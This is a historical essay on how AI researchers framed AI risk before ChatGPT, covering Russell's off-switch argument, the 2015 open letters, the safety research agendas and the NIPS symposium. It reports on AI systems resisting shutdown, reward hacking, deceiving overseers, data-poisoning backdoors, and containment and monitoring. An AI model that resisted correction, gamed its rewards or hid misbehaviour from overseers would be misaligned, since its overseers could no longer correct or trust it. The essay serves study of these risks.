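# How computer science researchers framed AI risk before large language models, 2015–2022

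## The research communities and their four ways of describing AI risk

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that builds machines to do tasks that take intelligence in people, such as recognising a face or translating a sentence. Much of its recent progress has come from machine learning, in which a program fits itself to examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Between about 2015 and November 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, researchers in these fields described the dangers of their work in four main ways: as unfair decisions, unreliable systems, lost jobs and threats to humanity as a whole. They built research fields around some of these dangers and mostly just talked about the others.

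The researchers belonged to several overlapping communities, each with its own annual conferences. Machine learning researchers met at NIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems, renamed NeurIPS in 2018) and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). People who worked on AI in general, including planning, logic and robotics, met at the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) and the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI). Language-processing researchers met at the conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), and data miners, who look for useful patterns in large databases, met at KDD. Many people published at more than one of these conferences, but each drew a different mix of researchers, so the results of a survey of "AI researchers" depend a good deal on which conferences' author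 lists the organisers used.

### How a worry becomes a research problem

Journal articles carry the most weight in most sciences, but in computer science a conference paper is also a formal publication, as Bao, Lu and Li (2025) point out in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*. Acceptance at NIPS or ICML weighs heavily when the field judges a researcher. Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) observe in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* that authors write their submissions to win over reviewers from the same community. Young researchers therefore take a career risk if they work on a danger that those reviewers do not recognise as a technical problem.

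Reviewers rely largely on benchmarks to decide which work to recognise. A benchmark is a public dataset with a scoring rule. Researchers fit a program to one part of the data, count its errors on another part, and rank it against everyone else's. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) traces the practice to the late 1980s, when a graduate student, David Aha, put several datasets online for anyone to download. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) adds that, after funding for AI had collapsed, the US government pushed the field towards measurable progress on tasks of military and commercial interest. Benchmarks gave newcomers a clear target, but they narrowed judgement to predictive accuracy and left out other qualities, such as whether anyone could explain a program's output. In a passage quoted in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), Koch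 and Peterson argue that if only record accuracy earns a high-status publication, the safest choice is to push a proven method a little further.

Birhane and colleagues read the 100 most cited NIPS and ICML papers from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019 sentence by sentence. Ninety-six presented performance as a virtue, 68 mentioned no societal need, and 98 mentioned no possible harm. Because the sample was limited to the most cited papers, and short papers leave little room for reflection, these counts are better evidence of what the community rewarded in print than of what its members believed.

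Researchers could get around the main conference reviewers through workshops, which are small meetings attached to a conference, usually with lighter reviewing. There, people can gather around a topic before the rest of the field accepts it. According to *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, machine learning began to form its own community within AI at a workshop in 1981. Advocates of deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, founded a separate conference in 2013, the International Conference on Learning Representations. Within a few years it ranked beside NIPS and ICML. Bao and colleagues followed the careers of more than 5,000 scientists through that change and found that those who stayed closest to their old topics published more but had less impact after 2012. This is a correlation, but it suggests that a change in what conferences valued could matter a lot to a career.

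### One loan program, four framings

A framing is a way of describing AI risk that specifies what the harm is, who causes it and who should fix it. A framing spreads when it gains papers, venues, measures and careers, and stalls when people keep voicing it but it gains few of these. All four framings can apply to the same ordinary system, such as a program that a bank fits to its old loan records and whose score decides who gets credit.

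Suppose that, among applicants who would repay a loan, the program rejects one in ten from one neighbourhood and one in four from another. Fairness researchers see that gap as the harm. They trace it to the records or to the designers' choices, and they say it should be fixed by the people who build the system, who can measure the gap and change the data or the program until it shrinks.

Robustness is a system's ability to keep working when its inputs are unusual, shifted or chosen by an adversary. A researcher who works on it would worry that scores based on records from good economic years may mean little in a recession, and that applicants may learn which answers raise their scores. These failures could affect any applicant's loan and the bank's own money, and the engineers again have an error rate to measure.

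If the program works well for everybody, the bank needs fewer loan officers, so the harm results from the program's success. This is technological unemployment, the loss of work because machines can do it more cheaply. The employer causes it by buying the cheaper option, and the usual remedies (retraining, taxes, income support) are up to governments. A machine learning researcher can therefore be sincerely concerned about unemployment without having a machine learning paper to write about it.

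The last framing starts from the program's goal. Suppose the bank tells the program to maximise expected profit, with no regard for the borrower's welfare, and lets it set the terms of each loan. If the most profitable customers are people who stay in debt for decades without quite defaulting, the program will favour them. At the scale of one bank this is a familiar abuse, and a regulator can stop it. Researchers who talk about existential risk, a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects, treat such lending as an early and minor case of a machine pursuing the wrong goal. They fear the same mismatch in a machine far more capable than the people overseeing it, and to prevent that they call for research on systems that nobody has built yet.

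The framings overlap, since a badly chosen goal can produce the unequal refusals as well as the endless debt. But they led researchers to very different work. Unequal errors and failures on shifted data can readily be scored on a test set, while it is not obvious how to score lost jobs or lost control of future machines that way.

### Stuart Russell's argument

Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, was the best-known computer scientist to argue that a machine with the wrong goal could be dangerous. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That’s a Problem* (2020) describes him as lead author of the widely used textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. He published a short version of the argument on the website Edge in November 2014. AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell’s description of AI risk* condenses it further, and researchers later responded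 to versions of the argument in surveys and interviews.

*If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) traces the risk to the way the field builds its systems. In what Russell calls the standard model, people supply a fixed objective and the machine picks whichever action has the highest expected value by that objective. This can go wrong without consciousness or malice if the machine is good at choosing actions and people are bad at stating what they want. Russell thinks people will nearly always be bad at this when the machine acts in the open world rather than on a game board.

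In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), Russell claims that when an objective depends on only *k* of the world's *n* variables, with *k* < *n*, a system optimising it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. Because those variables carry no weight in the objective, the system will give up any amount of them for the slightest gain in the ones that do. Russell compares this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. Suppose a borrower has 100 a week, of which *i* goes to the bank as interest and *r* remains to live on, so that *i* + *r* = 100. A program that maximises *i*, with no term for *r* and no other limit, chooses *i* = 100 and *r* = 0.

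In that example, the program changes *r* only because an equation links it to *i*. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, raises a related doubt about Russell's claim, which probably holds when the machine drives its chosen variables to unusual values but may not when the goal only requires plausible ones. Russell wrote "often", which allows for such exceptions.

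The next step in the argument is self-preservation. A machine cannot achieve its objective once it is switched off, so for almost any objective, actions that keep it running score better than actions that let it stop. Russell's slides for *Provably Beneficial AI* (2019) summarize the point: "You can’t fetch the coffee if you’re dead." The same reasoning applies to acquiring money, computing power and raw materials. If such a machine also plans better than its overseers, a modest error in its objective could become one that nobody can correct.

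*From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023) collects critics' objections to several of these links. Ben Garfinkel points out that most conceivable aeroplanes have a window open, since only one combination has them all shut, but engineers do not choose designs at random. Likewise, most possible goals favour self-preservation, but this is weak evidence about which goals engineers will select. Garfinkel also notes that understanding what an operator means is part of being intelligent, so a highly intelligent machine is less likely to misread its instructions. Eric Drexler questions whether advanced AI will be a single agent, and proposes instead a large collection of services with bounded tasks.

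Burden and colleagues, who study existential risk, think the argument is still plausible. Much seems to depend on whether engineers would notice misbehaviour in weaker machines and fix it before stronger ones arrived. Gradual progress would make this easier, but it would be harder if machines became good at hiding their misbehaviour.

Russell's remedy is to leave the machine uncertain about the objective. Suppose a robot is considering an action but does not know its value to the owner, *u*. Acting at once yields an average of E[*u*], and switching itself off yields 0. If the robot waits for an owner who does know *u*, the owner permits the action only when *u* is positive, so the average yield is E[max(*u*, 0)], which is never lower than either alternative. If *u* is equally likely to be +2 or −1, acting yields an average of 0.5 and waiting yields 1. The robot therefore has no incentive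 to prevent the owner from switching it off. The proof assumes that the owner judges *u* correctly, and Russell lists human irrationality among the open problems. Researchers published the general framework at NIPS in 2016 and the off-switch result at IJCAI in 2017.

### Two meanings of "AI safety"

Researchers came to call Russell's problem "alignment", the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users want. "AI safety" was a looser label. It could mean any work to make AI systems reliable, trustworthy and faithful to their operators' intentions, or only work to prevent catastrophe from future, highly capable AI. An engineer who tests the loan program on recession data is doing AI safety in the first sense but not the second.

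The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, would broaden the term further to cover all research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, including bias and invasions of privacy. They suspect that many safety researchers would accept this definition if shown it, but find that the same community often treats work on bias as marginal. They wrote after ChatGPT's release, and some of their evidence also dates from after it. But the term was already ambiguous before then, which makes survey answers from the period hard to interpret. A researcher who said that AI safety deserved more attention may have been thinking of human extinction, or of failures like one reported by Quanta Magazine, in which a self-driving car stalled in a San Francisco street because of something like a plastic bag blowing in the wind.

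### From the AAAI panel to ChatGPT

AI researchers had looked at these questions together before 2015. In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of AAAI, convened a panel on the long-term future of AI. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell and Sebastian Thrun, all prominent in machine learning or robotics. They met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had met in 1975 to consider the hazards of recombinant DNA.

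In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), the panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman, reported overall scepticism about an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever more intelligent machines, and about any large-scale loss of control. One subgroup suggested explaining to the public how unlikely such outcomes were. The chairs also reported support for research on verifying the behaviour of complex systems. Other subgroups discussed privacy, criminal uses of AI, legal liability and machines that simulate emotion. The interim report, a short summary, mentions neither discrimination by algorithms nor lost jobs. Members may have raised both, but these two of the four later framings were evidently not the panel's top concerns in 2009.

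In December 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton presented AlexNet at NIPS. This deep neural network made far fewer errors than its rivals on ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, and the field reorganised around the method. In *Intelligence Explosion*, slides from about five years after the panel, Selman recalled that the panellists had seen "no high urgency". He reported that the mood had since changed among a good fraction of AI researchers, mainly because machines had begun to see and hear. This is one participant's impression. Selman also said that researchers had no consensus about what to do.

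The subject reached the general public in 2014. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, published *Superintelligence*, a book about machines that far surpass the best human minds and might destroy humanity. In October the entrepreneur Elon Musk told an audience at MIT that AI was probably the biggest existential threat, and in December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full AI could end the human race. *Super-AI years away, if ever, but people still worry* (2015), a newsletter from the University of Georgia's AI institute, recounted these warnings with some scepticism. In its admittedly unscientific poll, nine of eleven current or former faculty members foresaw no existential threat. The first workshop on fairness in machine learning met at NIPS in December 2014, and in January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with existential risks, published an open letter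 on research priorities for AI.

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. In 2020 OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a large language model, or neural network trained on a vast quantity of text to predict the next word. Earlier language models had mostly needed separate training for each task. GPT-3 could summarise an article, add numbers or write a poem by following instructions in its input, and Burden and colleagues regard such models as the first to approach a general-purpose system.

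OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Researchers had known about large language models for years by then, and many were unimpressed. In spring 2022 Russell called such systems' understanding of language brittle and "often parrot-like", and Burden and colleagues, in a chapter published the following year, found the models generally not that useful for practical tasks. Both judgements were soon out of date. ChatGPT's release is an imprecise boundary, because anyone who answered a survey in 2021 or 2022 may already have seen GPT-3. But it introduced language models to millions of people outside research, and from then on researchers who spoke about AI risk were discussing a product that their students, relatives and government officials had tried.

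## Open letters and research agendas

In 2015 AI researchers began to sign public statements about the risks of their field. Two open letters that year each drew thousands of signatures. Smaller groups wrote research agendas, papers that describe problems in enough detail for others to start working on them. Signing a letter takes far less time than writing an agenda, so the two are evidence of different things.

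### Drafting the January 2015 letter

The first letter came out of a conference that the Future of Life Institute held in San Juan, Puerto Rico, in early January. According to the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the organisers barred journalists and promised not to share anyone's talk without permission, so that people could speak candidly. Sessions covered the economy, law and ethics, the timing of human-level AI, and the question "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" Bostrom and Bart Selman, who had co-chaired the sceptical AAAI panel, both spoke in the session on the intelligence explosion.

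Both camps also contributed to the text. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) wrote the longer document on which the letter was based, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. They thank Selman and Horvitz for feedback, as well as Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with superintelligent machines.

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) is a few paragraphs long and shares its title with a longer document. The signatories recommend more research to make AI "robust and beneficial", by which they mean that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They do not mention extinction, superintelligence or human-level machines, they refer to dangers only as "potential pitfalls", and they do not ask anyone to stop doing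 anything.

In an interview for Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015), Selman said he wanted the letter to calm the alarm journalists were spreading and draw attention to nearer problems, such as a mortgage company's program that digs too far into an applicant's data. He thought superintelligence was a question for "a few people". Viktoriya Krakovna, a founder of the institute, was dismayed that reporters had written about little else.

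### What the research priorities contained

Russell and colleagues split their list into short-term and long-term research. The short-term part opens with economic questions about which jobs machines will take and in what order, and whether a basic income or changes to schooling and tax would help people who lose their jobs. On law and ethics, they ask who is liable when a self-driving car crashes, how to protect privacy, and whether governments could define and enforce a ban on autonomous weapons.

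The computer science research falls under four headings. Verification means proving that a system has certain formal properties, and validity means making sure those are the right properties. Security means preventing deliberate manipulation by outsiders. Control is people's ability to correct a system once it is running.

A verification theorem has the form "if the environment satisfies φ, then the behaviour satisfies ψ". Even if the proof is correct, the machine can still do harm if φ is false in the real world or ψ was the wrong requirement. As an example of a wrong ψ, Russell and colleagues describe a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible, which repeatedly dumps its container on the floor and cleans up the same dirt.

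The long-term part uses the same headings to discuss machines that surpass people at most cognitive tasks. Under verification, it considers machines that rewrite themselves. Gödel's incompleteness theorem is an obstacle to the obvious way of verifying them, because a sufficiently powerful formal system cannot straightforwardly prove that a similar system is sound. Under security, the document proposes "containers" for systems whose goals nobody trusts. Under control, it covers Russell's worry that a machine will resist being switched off. Russell and colleagues justify this research by comparing it to home insurance. People insure their houses even though they will probably never burn down, and a modest research budget likewise requires only a non-negligible chance that such machines will be built.

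A researcher who expected superintelligence in several centuries, if ever, could support most of the document and would recognise the headings in the rest. It includes three of the four framings but omits unfair decisions by algorithms. It mentions race and gender only in a passage about who might lose income through automation.

### What the signatories agreed to

More than 70 people had signed the open letter by 11 January 2015, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The total later passed 11,000. Yann LeCun of Facebook and Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute, who both publicly played down the threat of superintelligence, signed the letter, as did Nick Bostrom and MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky.

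They could do so partly because the text was hard to disagree with. In *Artificial intelligence*, Sandberg (2015), an Oxford signatory, asks who in their right mind would not want AI to be beneficial, and answers that the field had traditionally concentrated on other things. Another early signatory, in The Conversation's *Artificial intelligence should benefit society not create threats*, takes the letter to be about reliable behaviour and sharing prosperity with people who have lost their jobs. CRASSH's *The future of artificial intelligence*, a Cambridge blog post from the week of the letter, also begins with jobs, liability and weapons, and puts human-level AI decades or possibly centuries away.

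The charity evaluator GiveWell had sent people to look for good arguments against worrying about advanced AI. In *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), its staff say they do not know whether the letter's signatories meant to endorse research on loss of control. If they did, GiveWell would take the problem more seriously. If they did not, they had signed without looking closely at the linked document, which GiveWell also found worrying because these were the people best placed to examine the question. This reasoning seems to treat either answer as grounds for concern, but it makes more sense as a point about neglect, because experts who have not thought about a danger cannot reassure anybody about it. It also means that the signatures do not help establish how many researchers feared losing control of AI.

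Signatures are weak support for the claim in *The AI Wars* (Conn, 2015), a post on the institute's own site, that few AI researchers worried about safety at the start of 2015 and that this "all changed quickly". A signature shows what someone was prepared to endorse that month, not what they believed a year earlier or worked on later.

Two of the signatories, Horvitz and Tom Dietterich, who was then president of AAAI, did explain themselves at length. Dietterich and Horvitz (2015), in *Rise of Concerns About AI*, an article for Communications of the ACM, the magazine of the main computing society, say that computer scientists should keep investigating loss of control, however unlikely and distant it seems to them. They give priority, though, to five nearer risks:

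- programming errors, including bad behaviour in situations that nobody foresaw
- cyberattacks, for example by tampering with training data
- the "Sorcerer's Apprentice", a machine that follows an instruction too literally, like a car that drives at 125 mph because its passenger asked to reach the airport as quickly as possible
- shared control, where a person has to take over from a machine without knowing what is going on
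- effects on jobs and the distribution of wealth

In "Rise of Concerns about AI" (2015), Thomas Dietterich and Eric Horvitz doubt that an intelligence explosion is possible, because computational complexity theory limits how well any algorithm can learn and reason. But they say that many stories about out-of-control superintelligence are variations on the Sorcerer's Apprentice, in which a system follows its instructions literally instead of doing what the user meant. This is one of Russell's central worries, and it is also on their list of five near-term risks, where the example is a car. The list again omits discrimination. They say that researchers were already working on the first four risks, whereas the fifth moves "beyond computer science" into economic policy.

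Horvitz had also started Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, which plans to review the field periodically for a century. Its founding document, which Russell and colleagues quote, lists loss of control to superintelligent machines as a topic. The first review panel, chaired by Peter Stone of the University of Texas, published *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* in 2016. The panel looked at eight areas of life in a typical North American city, including transport, health care and employment, and saw no sign that AI was an imminent threat to humanity. Because it was looking only 14 years ahead, the panel could leave most of the question of superintelligence to later panels.

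### The letter against autonomous weapons

The July letter left much less room for interpretation. It was Russell's idea, according to GBH's *Researchers Warn Against Autonomous Weapons Arms Race* (2015), and he and Toby Walsh, an AI professor in Sydney, announced it on 28 July at IJCAI in Buenos Aires. The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) defines autonomous weapons as ones that select and engage targets without human intervention. The definition includes a small armed drone that hunts for people who meet some description, and excludes cruise missiles and drones with a human pilot.

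The signatories argue that autonomous weapons need no rare materials, so once a major power starts building them, others will follow and mass production will make them cheap. They say the weapons will then reach the black market, and from there pass to terrorists, to dictators, and to warlords who want to kill a particular ethnic group. They call for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". Russell and colleagues had listed the feasibility of a ban among their research questions in January, six months before he joined this call for one.

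The signatories also gave a professional motive. They compared themselves to chemists and biologists, who had backed treaties against chemical and biological weapons, and feared that if a few colleagues built AI weapons, the public would turn against the whole field.

Tegmark (2015) reported in *Open letter on AI weapons* that over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 other people signed in the first days. Stop Killer Robots (2015), which campaigns for a ban, later counted 2,981 researchers among 20,171 signatories, or about 15%. The researchers' signatures are better evidence of their views than those on the January letter, because someone who thought a ban unwise or unworkable had a clear reason not to sign. But a ban is up to governments, and a machine learning researcher who signed had no obvious next step at work apart from declining to build the weapons. Later surveys also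 asked researchers about such weapons.

Some critics treated both letters as hostile to technology. A Washington think tank, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, called the people behind them Luddites. The organisers replied in the Future of Life Institute's *Think tank dismisses leading AI researchers as Luddites* that they did not aim to slow AI research but "to ensure its continuation". The institute's *What AI researchers say about risks from AI* quotes a review of researchers' public statements that found believers and sceptics in near agreement that a couple of bright people should start on the early problems, and that nobody should panic or try to ban the research.

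On 28 July 2026, exactly eleven years after the weapons letter, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government, in the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The organisers in 2015 had been careful to deny that they wanted to slow AI research, but these signatories, who worked for the companies doing it, wanted the means to control its speed.

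### A cleaning robot and five problems

In June 2016, six researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), which resembles a list of thesis topics. They focus on accidents, meaning unintended harmful behaviour that results from poor design. They sort accidents by where the design went wrong and illustrate them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

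"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) describes accidents that may happen when designers give an AI system the wrong objective. A robot rewarded only for getting its job done may knock over a vase in its way, which Amodei and colleagues call a negative side effect. They use the term reward hacking for cases where a system collects its reward in a way that defeats the purpose. For example, a robot rewarded when it sees no mess could disable its own vision.

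In other cases the designers know what they want but cannot check often enough whether the system is doing it. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and put stray phones aside, but the office staff will not answer a question about every object on the floor. Scalable oversight is the problem of getting good behaviour from only occasional checks.

Learning can also go wrong when the objective is right. A robot that experiments with ways of mopping needs safe exploration, because it should never try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. Habits it learned in an office may also be dangerous in a factory. This problem is called distributional shift, and a loan program faces it too when a recession arrives.

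The vase example illustrates Russell's argument on a small scale, since the robot will sacrifice anything its objective leaves out. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) credits the 2016 paper with turning Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's concerns into a technical agenda. The 2025 paper connects side effects to Bostrom's example of a machine that converts the Earth into paperclips because making them is its only goal, and scalable oversight to the supervision of a superintelligence.

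Amodei and colleagues deliberately leave out extreme scenarios. They think accidents can be discussed productively without them, and that such scenarios tend to produce imprecise speculation. This was a decision about presentation and does not mean they had only small accidents in mind. Two of the six co-authors, Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, had signed the January letter as graduate students. Dario Amodei had told GiveWell that one of the most serious and least studied risks might be a state using advanced AI to run its military strategy, which could upset nuclear deterrence.

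Once the problem was described as a robot that might break a vase, researchers could try out solutions and see why they failed. Designers could penalize the robot for any change to the room, measured as the distance *d*(*s*ₜ, *s*₀) between the room's current and starting states, but then the robot would also try to stop other people from moving anything. They could instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing, so that other people's changes no longer count. This fails when the robot is carrying a heavy box, because doing nothing would then mean dropping it.

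Statisticians already had a partial remedy for distributional shift. Suppose that borrowers of type *x* make up a share *p*₀(*x*) of a bank's old records and will make up a share *p*\*(*x*) of its future customers. The bank can weight each old record by *p*\*(*x*)/*p*₀(*x*), so that a type of borrower about to become twice as common counts double. This works only if a borrower of a given type is as likely to repay as before. A recession changes that likelihood, and the bank cannot test the assumption until it has repayment data from the new period. Amodei and colleagues consider relying on it dangerous because the program can fail without anyone noticing. They suggest training a speech recognition system on a standard dataset, then testing whether its confidence matches its accuracy on noisy or accented speech. A graduate student could run that experiment and report a score, which made it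 the kind of work that reviewers at NIPS or ICML knew how to judge.

It was unclear whether the answers would apply to far more capable machines. Amodei and colleagues thought their approach was likely to be useful for both short-term and long-term risks, though they admitted that the risk of larger accidents was hard to gauge. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still uses their robot example to explain the subject, but sets it in a house instead of an office.

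### Accidents with real machines

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe, then at New York University's AI Now Institute, found real failures that fit three of the five problems described in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Their workshop paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024), seems to have been written around 2020.

Their main example of the need for safe exploration is the Uber test car that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The software did not identify her as a pedestrian because she was crossing outside a crosswalk, and the operator at the wheel was looking at a phone. Uber's managers had a system for checking on their operators but rarely used it, and federal investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". Researchers had also worked on making machines safe to interrupt. But in a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016,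 the driver, who could have overridden the autopilot at any time, had come to rely on it and did not react.

As an example of side effects, Raji and Dobbe discuss Netflix, which released customers' viewing records for a public contest to improve its recommendations and was then sued over privacy. They argue that the term "side effect" suggests an oversight, but a company may knowingly accept harm to other people. Their example for scalable oversight is a cancer advice system that IBM built with a Houston hospital, which spent $62 million on it over five years. Privacy law prevented the system from using patient records, so it learned from guidelines and journal articles, and its advice was often too general to be helpful. The hospital dropped it before any doctor had used it on a patient. Raji and Dobbe's chronology is doubtful, since they link the failure to a drug discovery in 2018 but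 cite a 2017 article for the end of the project.

Raji and Dobbe picked cases to match the definitions, so the cases don't show how often accidents have such causes. The technical work can still help, since a car that recognised pedestrians outside crosswalks might not have killed the woman in Tempe, however careless the managers were. Raji and Dobbe are more convincing about who has to act. Amodei and colleagues had assumed well-meaning designers who make a technical mistake, but in these cases much of the remedy lay with managers, regulators and the people exposed to the system. Raji and Dobbe want the people exposed to have a say in what counts as safe.

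### The wider agenda of 2021

Steinhardt and John Schulman, who wrote the 2016 list with four others, helped revise it five years later. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) arranges the problems under four headings. Robustness now covers once-in-a-century events and deliberate attacks as well as ordinary shifts in data. Monitoring means detecting misuse, overconfidence and hidden abilities. Alignment includes the old problems of side effects and reward hacking. Systemic safety concerns the setting in which people use AI, including insecure computer networks and governments that make rash decisions in a crisis.

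Large language models prompted much of the new material. GPT-3 had learned arithmetic without explicit training, so its developers could not simply list its abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues advise large research groups to scan their models for dangerous abilities, such as producing instructions for bombs. They also worry about backdoors. An attacker could post a few doctored pictures on a public website, and a future face-recognition system trained on them could learn to open the door to anyone wearing a certain piece of jewellery.

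Amodei and colleagues had avoided extreme scenarios, but the new agenda has an explicit "emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks", the latter being rare but severe events. It raises the possibility that an advanced system will deceive its overseers because deception wins their approval, and compares this to Volkswagen designing its cars to evade emissions tests. Such concerns were now acceptable in an agenda by researchers at Berkeley, Google and OpenAI, though they still listed experiments for machine learning researchers to run on each danger.

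In "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" (2021), Hendrycks and colleagues partly agreed with Raji and Dobbe. They wrote that competition pushes companies to cut corners, and cited Boeing's 737 MAX, whose two crashes killed 346 people. But they were writing for technical researchers, and under systemic safety they mostly proposed more machine learning, such as programs that repair insecure code or forecast political events for leaders. Their agenda left out fairness, privacy and policy. They wrote that they "strongly support" work on fairness but left it to others. Amodei and colleagues had used the same phrase about fairness in 2016 before turning to accidents.

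## Safety and robustness at the conferences

By the time Hendrycks and colleagues published their agenda in 2021, researchers had been running safety workshops at the main AI conferences for five years. Three organisers of the first workshop had debated the subject in December 2015, at a NIPS symposium called "Algorithms Among Us". That symposium was held largely because machine learning researchers disliked how others described their work.

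### Why the field joined the public debate

In 2014 Google bought DeepMind for a rumoured £400 million, and Musk, who had invested in DeepMind, warned that "we are summoning the demon". The warning seemed ridiculous to people who were struggling to make programs recognise speech or objects in photographs. At the banquet after that year's NIPS, Neil Lawrence, then at the University of Sheffield, and a few colleagues discussed what the publicity might do to their research. They disagreed about which dangers mattered (Lawrence worried about privacy and personal data), but they all thought researchers should embrace the debate because otherwise someone else would speak for them.

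The question came up again in spring 2015, when Ulrike von Luxburg asked a panel at a small machine learning meeting on La Palma how far researchers were responsible for the moral side of their methods. Lawrence, one of the panellists, disliked the usual answer that this is for society to decide. Lawrence argued afterwards that society includes experts, and that those who build a technology are among the people who best understand what it may do.

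In July 2015 several leading researchers discussed the fear of AI at an ICML workshop on deep learning. *Brief Summary of the Panel Discussion at DL Workshop @ICML 2015* paraphrases their remarks from handwritten notes by Kyunghyun Cho, one of the organisers. Kevin Murphy of Google called the fear a huge distraction from problems such as climate change and inequality, and LeCun and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal agreed that it was oversold. Lawrence was more concerned about a "digital oligarchy" and unequal access to data. Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, wanted people to be ready for thinking machines but not afraid of them. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, hoped that very intelligent machines would mostly be interested in one another. He later wrote to Cho that he would never say there was nothing to worry about, because someone could train a childlike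 AI to be a child soldier.

In the last question, Cho asked what the panellists' companies would do if they built a truly working AI agent. Hassabis, LeCun and Murphy all replied that they expected thinking machines to emerge gradually from the work of many scientists, not from an accident in a single laboratory.

The NIPS committee revived an old format, the symposium, for longer sessions on topics of wide interest. Michael Osborne, Adrian Weller and Murray Shanahan proposed one on the effects of machine learning on society, and the committee chose it as one of three. *Algorithms Among Us*, a page from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, includes their statement of aims. They wanted the field to "engage with public discourse so as not to become the victim of it", which they thought had happened to genetic engineering. The four topics they named were privacy, military robotics,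 employment and liability. They did not name discrimination or extinction, although they gave part of the evening to superintelligence.

### The symposium of December 2015

The symposium ran from three in the afternoon until nine at night on 10 December in Montreal. Ariel Conn wrote the fullest account for the Future of Life Institute. The institute also co-sponsored the symposium, as Conn (2015) announced that day in *NIPS Symposium 2015*. In a shorter version for the Huffington Post, Conn warned that the remarks were arranged by topic, not necessarily in the order they were made. Krakovna, also from the institute, helped organise the symposium and wrote about it. The best independent check on these accounts is *NIPS 2015 by the day*, notes by a first-time attendee, apparently Stephanie Hyland, which cover the afternoon's two panels but not the evening's.

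The afternoon began with talks on economics and law. Ian Kerr, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, asked who is to blame when a self-driving car does what its programmers intended and hits a wall to save a child. He also asked whom to trust when a diagnostic program and a doctor disagree. Many people would say the doctor, but that is harder to defend if the program has the better record. In the next panel, on near-term issues, someone (the attendee was fairly confident it was Lawrence) said that encoding a single system of values in a machine might be futile.

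Almost everyone on stage agreed that AI could harm the job market, according to Conn. Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist, said that skills and institutions were not keeping up with technology. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, said, "I think the biggest challenge is the challenge of unemployment." LeCun pointed out that the world had recovered from the job losses caused by the steam engine, but Brynjolfsson and Ng thought technology was now changing too fast for the comparison to hold. Bostrom was unexpectedly optimistic, and noted that aristocrats, children and retired people had always enjoyed life without work.

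That agreement is hard to confirm from the other accounts. *NIPS 2015 by the day* mentions jobs as one of several topics in the near-term panel, along with driverless cars and medical mistakes, and Krakovna (2015), in *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning*, does not discuss them. LeCun's steam engine example also suggests that the panellists agreed more about disruption than about lasting unemployment. They suggested a basic income and paying people to go back to school, both of which were up to politicians. The attendee left Brynjolfsson's talk unsure how machine learning could help without wider economic change.

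The next panel was about whether and when anyone would build human-level AI, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI). LeCun said he did not know what "human-level intelligence" meant, because human intelligence is much less general than people like to think. He expected machines to lack the drives that make people harm one another, and saw no reason to build in an instinct for self-preservation. Conn and the attendee reported his point about drives in nearly the same words. That point is a good reply to films in which robots hate people, but it does not address Russell's earlier argument that a machine with almost any goal would have a reason to stay switched on, even without a built-in instinct.

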